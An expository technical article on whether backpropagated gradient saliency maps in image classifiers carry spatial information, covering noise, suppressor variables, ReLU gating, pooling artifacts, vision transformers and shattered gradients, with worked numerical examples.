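# Whether Backpropagated Gradients Carry Spatial Information

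## What a gradient saliency map shows, and what its critics deny

A gradient saliency map scores each pixel of a picture by how much an image classifier's output would change if that pixel changed very slightly. Researchers use these maps to find out which part of a photograph led a neural network to the answer "dog", for example. Critics reply that the maps are too noisy to read, that the high-scoring pixels are in the wrong places, or that the maps don't measure what people think they measure.

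An image classifier takes in numbers (for a colour photograph, a red, green and blue value for each pixel) and outputs one score per class, called a logit. A last step turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one, but saliency methods mostly work on the logit, because a drop in the "cat" score can raise the probability of "dog" even if the "dog" score stays the same.

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights across the image and computes a weighted sum of the numbers underneath at every position. These sums form another grid, called a feature map, with high values wherever the local pattern fits the weights. Each layer produces many feature maps, one per channel, and the next layer slides its own weights over those. Rectified linear units, or ReLUs, between the layers replace negative values with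 zero and leave positive values unchanged. For any given image, each unit is therefore either on or off, and this state is called its ReLU gate. The final layers combine the feature maps into logits.

Backpropagation computes derivatives in such a network by applying the chain rule layer by layer, from the output backward. At each ReLU, the derivative passes through if the gate is on and is blocked if the gate is off. In training, backpropagation is used to find how the output depends on the weights. To make a saliency map, one keeps the weights fixed and carries the calculation back to the pixels.

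### The recipe

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought this method to deep image classifiers. They ran an image through a network with five convolutional layers, trained on 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and picked the class with the highest logit. One backward pass gave the input gradient, which is the derivative of that logit with respect to every colour value of every pixel. They took the absolute value of each derivative, because the logit is also sensitive to pixels with strongly negative derivatives, and kept the largest of the three absolute values at each pixel. They then displayed the results, one number per pixel, as a picture.

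The network classified ten cropped and mirrored versions of each photograph. Simonyan and colleagues computed a map for each version and published the average of the ten. This averaging matters when people compare these maps, which introduced the method, with the speckled maps that a single backward pass tends to give.

Display choices also affect how clear a map is. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found that taking the absolute value of the gradient gave clearer maps for ordinary photographs, where a dark ball on a bright ground and a bright ball on a dark ground produce derivatives of opposite sign. For handwritten digits that are always white on black, discarding the sign loses useful information. The researchers also capped the scores at about the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise turn the rest of the map black.

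Simonyan and colleagues began their argument for gradient saliency maps with a linear model, in which the score is a weighted sum of pixels and the size of each weight defines the importance of its pixel. A deep network isn't linear, but close to any one image a first-order Taylor expansion approximates it by a linear function whose weights are the input gradient. Pixels with large derivatives are therefore those where a small change affects the score most. This much follows from calculus, but Simonyan and colleagues also expected these pixels to coincide with the object's location.

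There was some evidence that saliency maps can locate objects. In the 2013 ImageNet contest for drawing boxes around objects, a procedure built on the maps missed on 46.4% of test images, with five attempts allowed per image. The winner, which had trained on position labels, missed on 29.9%. The result is respectable for a network trained only on class labels, and it beat the fully supervised system that the same group had entered the year before (50.0%). The procedure used the map only to choose sample colours, taking the object's from the top 5% of pixels and the background's from the bottom 30%. A colour-segmentation program then drew the outline. The result shows that the brightest pixels fell on the object often enough to seed a segmentation. It doesn't show that the map as a whole traces the object, much less that it traces whatever the network relied on, which might have been part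 of the background, such as the grass behind a dog.

### Three complaints that need different evidence

Critics often conflate three claims: that the gradient is noisy, that it does not locate the evidence, and that it measures sensitivity when people want to measure contribution. Any of these could be true while the other two are false.

Raw gradient maps are noisy, and their bright pixels correspond only roughly to anything a person would point to. Smilkov and colleagues saw two possible reasons. Pixels scattered across the image may really be central to the classification, in which case the speckle accurately records an odd-looking process. Or the derivative may fluctuate sharply between images that no person could tell apart, in which case the speckle is specific to one exact input. The complaint about noise gains support if a photograph and an imperceptibly altered copy get the same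 label but very different maps, and loses support if their maps agree, including the speckle.

The claim about location is stronger. A map can highlight the right place or the wrong one whether it is smooth or speckled. Testing the claim requires knowing where the evidence is, and nobody knows that for an ordinary photograph. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* describes a photograph of a dog sitting with a book, which a network labels "greyhound". The gradient map is bright on the dog and also around the book. Examining the picture more closely won't show whether the map is wrong or the book affected the classification.

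*Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) modifies a dataset so that the features a model should rely on are known in advance. If the model demonstrably uses a planted feature, a gradient map can be judged by whether it finds that feature. Other researchers delete the top-ranked pixels and retrain the model. In *Efficient Saliency Maps for Explainable AI* (Mundhenk, Chen and Friedland, 2019), the plain gradient scored 0.04 on this test, where zero means that keeping the top pixels and removing them gave the same result.

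The complaint that gradients measure sensitivity rather than contribution is partly a matter of definition. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a pixel changes by a very small amount. Contribution is how much of the output is due to the pixel having its actual value instead of a stated baseline value. A derivative is a sensitivity by definition, but experiments can show how much the two rankings of pixels differ in a real network. They differ under saturation, where a feature has already pushed the output as far as it will go, so the derivative is close to zero even though the feature accounts for the result. They agree if the network is nearly linear between the baseline and the image and all pixels differ from the baseline by similar amounts. One can also estimate contribution without a derivative by covering part of the image and recording how the output changes, as *Visualizing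 and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) did.

Backpropagation returns the exact derivative of the logit at the given input, apart from rounding, and none of the three complaints is about its accuracy. The dispute is about what a person may conclude from the derivative, and researchers have never agreed on what that conclusion should be. Zhou and colleagues note that there is no consensus on what "attribution" means. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, argue that every method of dividing a prediction among its inputs rests on assumptions, such as the choice of baseline, and that the question of which of two conflicting maps is correct is usually ill-posed until someone states those assumptions.

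### What the gradient of a linear classifier leaves out

The simplest classifier is f(x) = w·x + b, where x is the list of pixel values, w a list of weights and b a constant. Its gradient with respect to x is w, which does not depend on x, so the gradient is the same for every image.

Suppose the image is a strip of four pixels and the classifier adds them up, with weights w = (1, 1, 1, 1) and bias b = 0. A bright object at the left end gives the image (5, 0, 0, 0), and the same object at the right end gives (0, 0, 0, 5). Both images produce a logit of 5 and a saliency map of (1, 1, 1, 1). With unequal weights, such as w = (3, 1, 1, 1), the map is brightest on the left wherever the object is. The map describes the classifier correctly but contains no information about where the object is in the image.

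An obvious fix, called gradient × input, is to multiply each derivative by the value of its pixel. For the adding classifier, this gives (5, 0, 0, 0) for one image and (0, 0, 0, 5) for the other, so the object shows up in the right place, and the scores sum to the logit. Smilkov and colleagues observe that in a linear system it makes sense to treat weight times value as the pixel's contribution to the total.

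With equal weights, gradient × input reproduces the image, so the position information in the map comes from the image and not from the classifier. In photographs, the same effect can make a map look more convincing than it should, because a sharp black-and-white edge in the picture produces a sharp edge in the product even if the gradient has none there. Smilkov and colleagues warn about this and also describe the opposite failure. If black is stored as zero, a black pixel always scores zero, so the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the classifier correctly detects it.

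Suppose white is 9 and black is 0, the image is (9, 9, 0, 9), and the classifier responds to darkness, with w = (−1, −1, −1, −1). Gradient × input gives (−9, −9, 0, −9), a nonzero score for every pixel except the ball, because it implicitly uses a black image as its baseline. Multiplying the gradient by each pixel's difference from an all-white image instead gives (0, 0, 9, 0). Both results are correct for their baselines, and a pixel's contribution is undefined until a baseline is stated.

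Unlike a linear model's gradient, a deep network's gradient changes from image to image. If the network's only nonlinear parts are ReLUs, the logit is exactly linear in the pixels as long as no ReLU switches on or off, and the pattern of active ReLUs determines the weights of that linear function. Any information such a network's gradient carries about position in a particular image must therefore come through that pattern.

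### Two pixels, one of them without class information

The linear case has a further difficulty that gradient × input does not solve. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) described it for brain recordings in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. One sensor picks up the signal of interest s together with a strong disturbance d, such as the heartbeat, and another picks up only the disturbance. If we treat the two sensors as two pixels, then x1 = s + d and x2 = d.

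The best classifier subtracts one from the other. With w = (1, −1) the output is x1 − x2 = s, and the disturbance is gone. Let s be +1 for one class and −1 for the other:

| s | d | x1 | x2 | Output | Gradient | Gradient × input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 7 | 8 | 7 | +1 | (1, −1) | (8, −7) |
| −1 | 7 | 6 | 7 | −1 | (1, −1) | (6, −7) |
| +1 | 5 | 6 | 5 | +1 | (1, −1) | (6, −5) |

The value x2 = 7 occurs with both classes, and no amount of data on x2 alone would let anyone guess the class better than chance. Yet the gradient is equally large at x1 and x2, so a saliency map would show two equally bright pixels. Gradient × input does no better, and for one of the three images it gives x2 the larger magnitude. Haufe and colleagues conclude that the two nonzero weights imply only that the signal is present in at least one of the channels.

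Statisticians call x2 a suppressor variable. It has no statistical association with the target, but it improves the prediction by cancelling noise in another variable. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, worked out how much weight the optimal linear classifier gives it. If the noise in x1 and x2 has standard deviations s1 and s2 and correlation c, the weight on x2 is −c·s1/s2 times the weight on x1, the informative feature. The weight on x2 is zero only if the two noises are uncorrelated, and its magnitude has no upper limit. With noise three times as large in x1 as in x2 and a correlation of 0.8, the weight on x2 is 2.4 times as large in magnitude as the weight on x1, so keeping only the brightest pixels would discard x1.

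For linear models, Haufe and colleagues remedy this problem by replacing each weight with the covariance between that input and the classifier's output. In the two-pixel case the output is s, which varies with x1 and is unrelated to x2, so x2 correctly scores zero. But a covariance has to be computed from a dataset, and a saliency map uses only the network and one image. Wilming and colleagues found a similar pattern among a dozen or so explanation methods, where those that gave the suppressor exactly zero all explicitly used statistics of the training data.

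The same thing can happen in non-linear models, as Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) show in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. In their example, the class depends on whether two hidden signals s1 and s2 have the same sign, and the three inputs are x1 = s1 + d, x2 = s2 − d and x3 = d. The ideal classifier computes (x1 − x3)(x2 + x3), which equals s1·s2. Its gradient is proportional to (s2, s1, s1 − s2), so it varies from one input to the next, as a deep network's does. But the suppressor x3 has zero gradient only when the two signals are equal. When they have opposite signs, as they do for every member of one of the two classes, x3 has the largest gradient in magnitude of the three inputs.

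Images can have the same structure. In the benchmark *XAI-TRIS* (2023), the class depends on small block shapes laid over a noisy background, so the informative pixels are known exactly. If the noise is spatially smooth, the background next to a shape resembles the noise on top of it, and a network can use those background pixels as suppressors to subtract the noise from the shape. Similarly, a patch of bare wall in a photograph might reveal the lighting and so help a network discount a shadow on a face. It is much less clear how often trained networks do this with real photographs. Wilming and colleagues concede that real suppressors will seldom be perfectly unrelated to the class, and that it is uncertain what score such suppressors should get.

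### Pixels a network uses, and pixels where class information lies

A bright x2 correctly shows that the classifier uses x2. Setting the weight on x2 to zero changes the output to s + d, which is nearly useless when d is large. A pixel-deletion test would therefore also show that x2 is important to the classifier. The map is misleading only if someone reads it as showing where the class information is.

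The interpretation people need depends on their task. Haufe and colleagues contrast a brain-computer interface, which only has to decode a patient's mental state accurately, with a surgeon who must decide where to cut. A surgeon who relies on classifier weights to make that decision may remove the wrong tissue.

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) tested this choice experimentally with Shapley values, a rule from game theory for dividing credit among features. One version credits only the features the model uses. For a linear model, a feature's credit is its weight times its distance from its average, which is gradient × input with the average as baseline. The other version also spreads credit over correlated features. On a model of loan defaults, hypothetical applicants who changed the features ranked highest by the first version lowered their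 predicted risk far more than those who followed the second. In a search for 40 relevant genes among 1,000, the second version recovered more of the true ones. Chen and colleagues conclude that neither version is right in general, though they think fidelity to the model suits most uses of explanation methods. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that crediting a suppressor is always an error. The second version can also credit suppressors, since Wilming and colleagues derived a nonzero score for x2 under it as well.

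The suppressor argument still holds against careless readings of saliency maps. A pathologist who sees a bright region on a tissue image will probably assume the region is related to the disease, and Wilming and colleagues worry that such maps could reinforce false beliefs. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) adds that changing a suppressor may alter a model's prediction without affecting the real-world outcome. In the brain example, silencing the heartbeat sensor would change the classifier's output but not the patient's mental state.

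The plain gradient is computed from one network and one image, so it can't distinguish a pixel that carries information about the class from one that helps the network cancel noise in another pixel. It is unreasonable to fault the gradient for this, but a fair test can check whether its large values fall on the pixels the network uses.

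## How position passes backwards through a network

The backward pass starts from a single number, the derivative of the logit with respect to itself, which is 1, and ends with a number for every pixel. Tracing a gradient back from the logit shows which layers introduce information about position.

### Global average pooling gives every location the same gradient

Many convolutional classifiers, including the widely used ResNets, end with global average pooling, which replaces each feature map by the mean of its values. A final layer then takes a weighted sum of the means. Let A_k(i, j) be the value in cell (i, j) of feature map k, Z the number of cells in a map, and w_k the weight that the class gives to map k. With a constant b, the logit is

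S = b + Σ_k w_k · (1/Z) · Σ_ij A_k(i, j)

Each cell appears in this sum once, multiplied by w_k/Z, so

∂S/∂A_k(i, j) = w_k/Z

The right-hand side contains neither i nor j. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) derives this result and also describes it as a backward step, in which the pooling layer receives the weight w_k and divides it equally among the cells it averaged.

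Suppose a network computes its logit by averaging one 2 × 2 feature map and multiplying the mean by a weight of 8, with no constant. If the top-left cell is 4 and the others are 0, the mean is 1 and the logit is 8. Raising either the top-left cell to 5 or the bottom-right cell to 1 brings the logit to 10. The gradient is 8/4 = 2 in all four cells, whichever cell contains the 4.

This gradient contains information about the class, because w_k differs from one feature map to the next, but none about location. The contributions do differ by location, since the top-left cell accounts for the whole logit. Calculating them requires the activations, which Grad-CAM uses to produce its maps.

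### When every location has its own weight

Older networks such as AlexNet and VGG-16 flatten their last feature maps into one long list of cells instead of averaging them. They then pass the list to a fully connected layer with a separate weight for each cell. If that layer produces the logit directly, the gradient at cell (i, j) of map k is that cell's weight, w_k(i, j). In a 2×2 map with a weight of 5 for the top-left cell and 1 for the other three, the gradient is 5 at the top left and 1 elsewhere.

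The gradient now varies by location but, as with the four-pixel linear classifier, it is the same for every image, so it can't show where the object is. AlexNet and VGG-16 actually have three fully connected layers with ReLUs between them. The image determines which ReLUs are active, so the gradient reaching the last feature maps can change from one image to another.

### How the gates bring position back

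Suppose the 2 × 2 feature map comes from a 3 × 3 image. A convolution sums the four pixels in each 2 × 2 window and subtracts 1. Its output goes through a ReLU, and global average pooling and the weight of 8 follow as before. The table shows the calculation for a bright pixel in one corner and then in the opposite corner. Slashes separate the rows of each grid.

| | Bright pixel at top left | Bright pixel at bottom right |
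|---|---|---|
| Image | 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 5 |
| Convolution output | 4 −1 / −1 −1 | −1 −1 / −1 4 |
| Feature map after the ReLU | 4 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 4 |
| Logit | 8 | 8 |
| Gradient at the feature map | 2 2 / 2 2 | 2 2 / 2 2 |
| Gradient below the ReLU | 2 0 / 0 0 | 0 0 / 0 2 |
| Gradient at the pixels | 2 2 0 / 2 2 0 / 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 / 0 2 2 / 0 2 2 |

The two gradients are identical at the feature map but differ one step lower, because the ReLU passes the gradient back only where the convolution output was positive. The convolution then multiplies each nonzero value by the kernel weights, which are all 1 here, and passes the results back to the four pixels in its window, so the gradient map moves with the bright pixel.

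Without the ReLU, the pixel gradient would be 2 4 2 / 4 8 4 / 2 4 2 for both images. Each value depends only on how many windows contain that pixel, which is four for the centre pixel and one for a corner pixel.

The gates supply a rather coarse position. In the left-hand column, the map gives the same score to the bright pixel and the three black ones beside it, since brightening any of the four would raise the same sum. The gates also don't record how strongly a feature is present. If we add a faint spot to the first image, making it 5 0 0 / 0 0 0 / 0 0 2, the feature map becomes 4 0 / 0 1 and the logit becomes 10. The bright spot accounts for 8 of this and the faint one for 2, but the pixel gradient is 2 2 0 / 2 4 2 / 0 2 2. Both spots score 2, and the black pixel in the centre scores highest because it belongs to both active windows. The gradient correctly measures how sensitive the logit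 is to each pixel, but a person using it to find the evidence would look in the wrong place.

Max pooling adds positional information to the gradient in a similar way. It shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest value in each small window, and its backward step sends the whole gradient to the cell that held this value and zero to the others. For a window with rows (1, 7) and (3, 2), all of the gradient goes to the top-right cell. Average pooling would give each cell a quarter of the gradient, whatever the values were.

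In *There and Back Again*, Rebuffi, Fong and colleagues (2020) connect these location-by-location values to training. A convolution adds the same constant, called the bias, at every location, so the derivative with respect to the bias is the sum of the gradients arriving at each location. In the example, those gradients are 2, 0, 0 and 0. A gradient map at a hidden layer can therefore be read as the contribution each location would make to a training update of a shared bias. In a layer that feeds directly into global average pooling, every location would contribute equally.

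### How much depends on the gates and how much on the class

Real networks have many layers of gates, and Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, examined how far these gates determine the final picture. They first worked out what each type of layer needs from the forward pass to run backwards. Convolutional and fully connected layers need nothing, because their backward step uses only the weights. A ReLU needs its gates, and a max-pooling layer needs the position of each maximum, which the researchers call a pooling switch. In the networks they studied, the image therefore affects the backward pass only through gates and switches, apart from a normalisation step in AlexNet that made little difference.

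They then built eight versions of the backward pass from three yes-or-no choices: whether to use the pooling switches or send each gradient to the centre of its window, whether to apply the ReLU gates, and whether to set negative gradients to zero. The plain gradient uses the switches and the gates and keeps negative values. DeconvNet, an earlier visualisation method, uses the switches, ignores the gates and removes negative gradients. A hybrid, close to what is now called Guided Backprop, uses the switches and the gates and removes negative gradients.

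In the most informative experiment, Mahendran and Vedaldi kept the gates and switches from one photograph fixed and changed the neuron whose gradient they computed. They tried the most active neuron, a randomly chosen neuron, and a random positive mixture of all the neurons in the layer. The resulting pictures barely differed, especially for the deepest layers. Maps of the final class neurons did pick out the foreground object, but they picked out much the same object whichever class neuron was used. Mahendran and Vedaldi concluded that the gates and switches dominate the output and that such maps reveal little about an individual neuron.

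This comparison was made by eye, on pictures each rescaled to its own range, so it doesn't measure how similar the maps were. Mathematically, gradients for different classes don't have to be similar. If the small network above had a second feature map with gates open only at the bottom right, a class that used only the first feature map would get a gradient at the top left, and a class that used only the second would get one at the bottom right, with the same image and the same gates. The gates limit where a gradient can go, and the class weights determine how the routes combine. In AlexNet, evidently, different combinations produced pictures that looked alike.

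Better evidence that the gates matter for location comes from Mahendran and Vedaldi, who used the maps to seed a colour-segmentation program on 4,276 photographs with hand-marked objects. They scored the area shared by the predicted and true outlines as a percentage of the area covered by either. With VGG-16, the plain gradient scored 56.3 and the hybrid 56.2. DeconvNet, which differs from the hybrid only in that it leaves out the gates, scored 48.2. A fixed blob, the same for every photograph, scored 46.3, so removing the gates removed most of the hybrid's advantage over the blob. The blob's score also suggests that the segmentation program accounted for much of the score in every case. Fewer than half of the object categories were among the classes the network had learned. The maps seem to locate a generic foreground object.

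The switches also contain a lot of information. When the researchers trained a second network to reconstruct the photograph from the first network's output, its error was 36% lower with the switches alone than with the gates alone. Adding the gates to the switches cut the error by another 15%. But reconstructing a whole image is a different task from separating an object from its background, and DeconvNet gave a nearly uniform response for deep neurons even though it had the switches.

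In the middle layers of a network, a neuron at one place in a feature map depends on only part of the image, so its gradient is zero outside that part. This is a simpler explanation for some of the apparent localisation. Mahendran and Vedaldi found a response of the same extent when they replaced the learned weights with random ones. A class logit usually depends on the entire image, so its gradient isn't restricted in this way.

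Rebuffi and colleagues found a related trade-off in networks trained on ImageNet and on the PASCAL VOC photographs, where features closer to the input are less sensitive to the class. Under global average pooling, the gradient at the last feature maps carries information about the class but none about location. The gradient does carry spatial information nearer the pixels, but much of it may be shared between classes.

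### Grid patterns that come from the architecture

Some of the spatial pattern in a gradient map comes from the spacing of the convolution windows rather than from the image. Convolutions often move their window by more than one pixel at a time, and the size of the step is called the stride. With a stride of 2, windows three pixels wide cover pixels 1–3, 3–5 and 5–7 of a seven-pixel row, so pixels 3 and 5 belong to two windows and the rest to one. If every kernel weight is 1 and a gradient of 2 arrives at each window, the pixels receive 2, 2, 4, 2, 4, 2, 2. Odena, Dumoulin and Olah (2016), in *Deconvolution and Checkerboard Artifacts*, point out that the unevenness multiplies in two dimensions, where some pixels belong to four windows and others to one, producing a checkerboard pattern.

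If the window size is a multiple of the stride, every pixel away from the edges belongs to the same number of windows, but the gradient can still be uneven. With windows four pixels wide and a stride of 2, each of these pixels belongs to two windows. But odd-numbered pixels are multiplied by the first and third kernel weights, and even-numbered pixels by the second and fourth. If the two pairs of weights have different sums, the grid returns. Odena and colleagues report that networks often learn kernels with this effect.

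Patterns in gradients can also pass into generated images. Some image generators learn from the gradients of a second network that evaluates their output. In experiments, when the first layer of this second network had a stride of 2, the generated images showed a strong pattern repeating every two pixels. The pattern was very mild when that layer was an ordinary convolution.

Overlapping max-pooling windows have the same problem. A cell that lies in four windows can hold the maximum in all of them and receive four gradients, while its neighbour may receive only one. Pooling windows that are as wide as their stride don't overlap, which is why researchers chose them for a network that plays the video game CoinRun. Even without overlap, max pooling leaves isolated spikes in the gradient, because it sends each window's entire gradient to one cell.

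In *Saliency strikes back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) split the gradient in a ResNet-50 into coarse and fine spatial patterns. The share of fine detail jumped at each max-pooling layer as the gradient passed backwards. A similar jump appeared in an untrained network, so training can't be its main cause. Replacing max pooling with average pooling reduced the jump. They found similar results in VGG-16.

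Muzellec and colleagues tried to repair the gradient by blurring it, which removes its finest patterns. They scored the maps by how quickly the class probability rose when they added the top-ranked pixels to a blank image, and how quickly it fell when they deleted those pixels from the photograph. Blurring raised the plain gradient's score from 0.18 to 0.27, but they had chosen the amount of blurring to maximise this score on a different set of photographs. On a second test of faithfulness, the result hardly changed (0.40 before blurring and 0.39 after).

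They regard the fine patterns as noise, partly because the blurred gradient predicted the effect of small image changes almost as well as the original. That can't be true for every change. The network is more sensitive to the pixels that the grid highlights, so if someone alters only those pixels by a tiny amount, the output will change as the original gradient predicts. But the grid carries no information about the photograph, because it stays in place if the dog moves one pixel to the left.

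### Vision transformers

Many current image classifiers are vision transformers. A typical one cuts the image into square patches, often 16 × 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. It adds a code for the patch's position in the image. Its attention layers then mix the tokens by giving each one a weighted average of information from all the others. Attention has no built-in grid, and *Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (2026) notes that these models get their spatial information from the relations between patches and from the position codes.

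In the original vision transformer, the logit depends on the last layer's output only through the class token, an extra token that doesn't correspond to any patch. The gradient with respect to every patch token at that output is therefore exactly zero. Transformers that average their patch tokens at the end instead give every patch token the same gradient, w_k/Z, as in a convolutional network with global average pooling. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) identifies the class token and attention as the features that break the assumptions of saliency methods designed for convolutional networks.

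Position appears in the gradient one attention step lower. Suppose the class token puts a weight of 0.2 on itself, 0.5 on the first of four patches and 0.1 on each of the others. If a gradient of 10 arrives at the class token, the patches receive 5, 1, 1 and 1 through this weighted average. The image determines the attention weights, so they affect the gradient in a similar way to the ReLU gates.

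But a ReLU gate stays the same when a pixel changes very slightly, and an attention weight doesn't. Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues (2026), in *DAVE*, write each transformer layer as F(X) = L(X)X + B, where X is the list of tokens, B is a constant and L(X) is a linear operation that itself depends on X. By the product rule, the derivative has two parts:

DF = L(X) + (DL(X))X

The first part is the operation the layer applies to this image. The second is how that operation would change if the image changed. For a ReLU, L(X) is a pattern of zeros and ones, so the second part is zero except at the switching point. For attention, the second part is generally not zero, and Wróbel and colleagues argue that it can amplify unstable fine detail. A transformer's gradient therefore reflects both where the information came from and how the routing would change.

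The patches also leave a visible grid. Each pixel affects the network only through its own patch's token, and every patch goes through the same weights. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) compared a transformer with two ResNets and found that the transformer's maps relating test images to training images consistently had a patchwork structure. The paper attributes this to gradients being computed independently within each patch, but that is true only of the last backward step, because the gradients that reach the tokens have already passed through attention between patches. According to Nishankar and colleagues, transformers that restrict attention to local windows, such as Swin, can also leave marks along the window borders.

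Wróbel and colleagues try to separate the part of the gradient that comes from the image from the part that comes from the architecture. Their method drops the second part of the derivative, computes maps for many slightly rotated copies of the image with a little added noise, rotates the maps back and averages them. Patterns that move with the object line up in the average, while patterns fixed to the frame blur. They then multiply the result by the image. On a standard transformer, this put 79% of the total score inside the box around the object, compared with 55% for gradient × input. The 79% is the result of all the steps together, and a high score inside the box doesn't prove what the network used.

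### Where the gradient has no spatial information

The claim that gradients carry no spatial information is exactly true of a logit's gradient at feature maps that feed directly into global average pooling, because the gradient is w_k/Z at every cell of map k, for every image. If a network instead flattens its last feature maps into a single fully connected layer, the gradient there differs between locations but is still the same for every image, so it can't show where an object is in a particular image.

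Pixel gradients in an ordinary ReLU network can carry spatial information because the gates and pooling switches depend on the image. In the 3 × 3 example, the gates and switches move the gradient from one corner to the other while the gradient at the feature map stays uniform. The argument from w_k/Z that pixel gradients can't locate anything fails because the calculation stops one layer too early.

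It is more plausible to make the weaker claim that position in a pixel gradient is often a poor guide to the evidence for a particular class. An open gate passes back the same gradient whether a feature is faint or strong, strides and patches add a grid pattern to it, and in AlexNet the choice of class made little visible difference. How poor a guide it is depends on the trained network, so the chain rule alone is not enough to determine it.

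## Why the gradient at a single input is noisy

A function can follow a straight line almost perfectly while its derivative swings wildly. Take

f(x) = x + 0.01 sin(1000x)

The sine term is never larger than 0.01, so on an ordinary graph f looks like the line y = x. The derivative is

f′(x) = 1 + 10 cos(1000x)

which swings between −9 and 11. Differentiation multiplies the height of a ripple by its frequency, so a ripple of height 0.01 and frequency 1000 becomes a swing of 10 in the slope. Increasing x by about 0.003 is enough to take the slope from its highest value to its lowest.

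At x = 0 the derivative is 11. Multiplying it by the size of a step gives a prediction of how much f will change:

| Step from x = 0 | Predicted change | Actual change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.0011 | 0.0011 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | 0.0094 |
| 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.0046 |
| 1 | 11 | 1.008 |

The prediction is accurate for the smallest step and about eleven times too large for the largest. At x = 0.00314, the derivative is −9, so the prediction from there for a step of 1 would have the wrong sign.

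Suppose a logit depends on two pixels as 2x1 + x2 + 0.01 sin(1000x2). For any change large enough to see, changing x1 affects the logit about twice as much as changing x2 by the same amount. At x2 = 0, however, the gradient is (2, 11), so a saliency map shows x2 as much brighter than x1. At x2 = 0.0016 the gradient is (2, 0.7), and x1 is brighter. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, one brightness step in an ordinary 8-bit image is 0.0039, so changing x2 by less than half a step reverses the ranking.

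### The same ripple in a ReLU network

A ReLU network can produce almost the same function. The expression t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − 0.5) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 0.5, then falls back to 0 at x = 1. Applying t twice gives two peaks, and applying it three times gives four. Ten such layers, with two ReLUs each, produce a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces whose slopes alternate between 1,024 and −1,024. If the network multiplies this zigzag by 0.01 and adds x, its output never differs from x by more than 0.01, but its slope alternates between 11.24 and −9.24.

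An image classifier built from ReLUs divides the space of possible images into regions. The gradient is constant within each region. At the border between two regions, a ReLU switches and the gradient jumps, although the output doesn't.

This zigzag was built by hand, and a trained classifier might not behave like it. Smilkov and colleagues looked for similar fluctuations in a trained network. They added faint random noise, with a standard deviation of 0.01, to a photograph and computed the gradient along the straight line from the original image to the noisy one. A person can't tell the two images apart, and the network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed considerably. They divided each derivative by the largest in the whole gradient, so a uniform change in the gradient's size can't explain the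 fluctuations.

One pixel in one photograph illustrates such fluctuations but doesn't show how common they are. Smilkov and colleagues conjectured that fluctuating derivatives cause the speckle, and asked for further evidence.

### Shattered gradients

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (2017), Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues studied how these fluctuations depend on depth. They wanted to know why very deep networks are hard to train, but they measured the derivative of the output with respect to the input. Their smallest networks had one input, one output, 200 ReLUs in each hidden layer, and random, untrained weights. They computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced input values between −2 and 2.

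With one hidden layer, the derivative is the sum of the output weights of the ReLUs that are on. As x increases, the ReLUs switch on one at a time and each adds one random weight to the sum. The derivative therefore takes a random walk, and neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, so its value at one input gave almost no information about its value at the next. A 50-layer residual network (ResNet), which has skip connections that add a layer's input to its output, fell between these extremes.

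The theory behind this result counts paths. A gradient in a ReLU network is a sum over all the paths from a unit to the output. Each path contributes the product of its weights if every ReLU along it is on, and nothing otherwise. When the weights are random with mean zero, different paths contribute uncorrelated amounts, so two inputs have correlated gradients only to the extent that they share active paths. Suppose each input turns on half of the ReLUs in every layer, and a quarter are on for both inputs. After L layers, a fraction 1/2^L of the paths is active for one input and 1/4^L for both. The correlation is the ratio of the two:

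correlation = (1/4^L) / (1/2^L) = 1/2^L

A skip connection passes the gradient back unchanged whatever the input is, which preserves some of the correlation between gradients at different inputs. Balduzzi and colleagues analysed a simplified residual layer that adds W·ReLU(x) to x, where W is a matrix of weights. Each layer doubles the variance of the gradient, with the skip connection and the ReLU branch contributing equally. It multiplies the covariance between the gradients at two inputs by only 3/2, because the ReLU branch contributes half as much when the inputs differ. The correlation after L layers is therefore (3/4)^L, which still falls exponentially with depth.

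It falls far more slowly with batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and variance over a batch of images. If a factor β also scales the ReLU branch, the correlation in a deep network is roughly 1/(β√L). The table gives values for β = 1:

| Layers | Plain network, 1/2^L | Residual, (3/4)^L | Residual with batch normalisation, about 1/√L |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.056 | 0.32 |
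| 24 | 0.00000006 | 0.001 | 0.20 |
| 50 | practically 0 | 0.0000006 | 0.14 |

For a 100-layer residual network with batch normalisation, Balduzzi and colleagues calculate a correlation of 0.1 when β = 1 and 0.7 when β = 0.1.

All these formulas assume fully connected layers of equal width, N units each, and random weights with variance 2/N. They also assume that half of the ReLUs are on for each input and a quarter are on for both, as if whether a ReLU is on for one input were independent of whether it is on for the other. This is reasonable for two unrelated images, but the formulas don't apply to two nearly identical photographs, because almost all the ReLUs are in the same state for both. The evidence about neighbouring inputs comes from the one-dimensional experiment, where neighbours were about 0.016 apart. Balduzzi and colleagues also tested convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, a set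 of 32 × 32 photographs in ten classes. Similarities between the gradients of different images disappeared with depth in the plain networks but were still visible at 50 layers in the residual ones.

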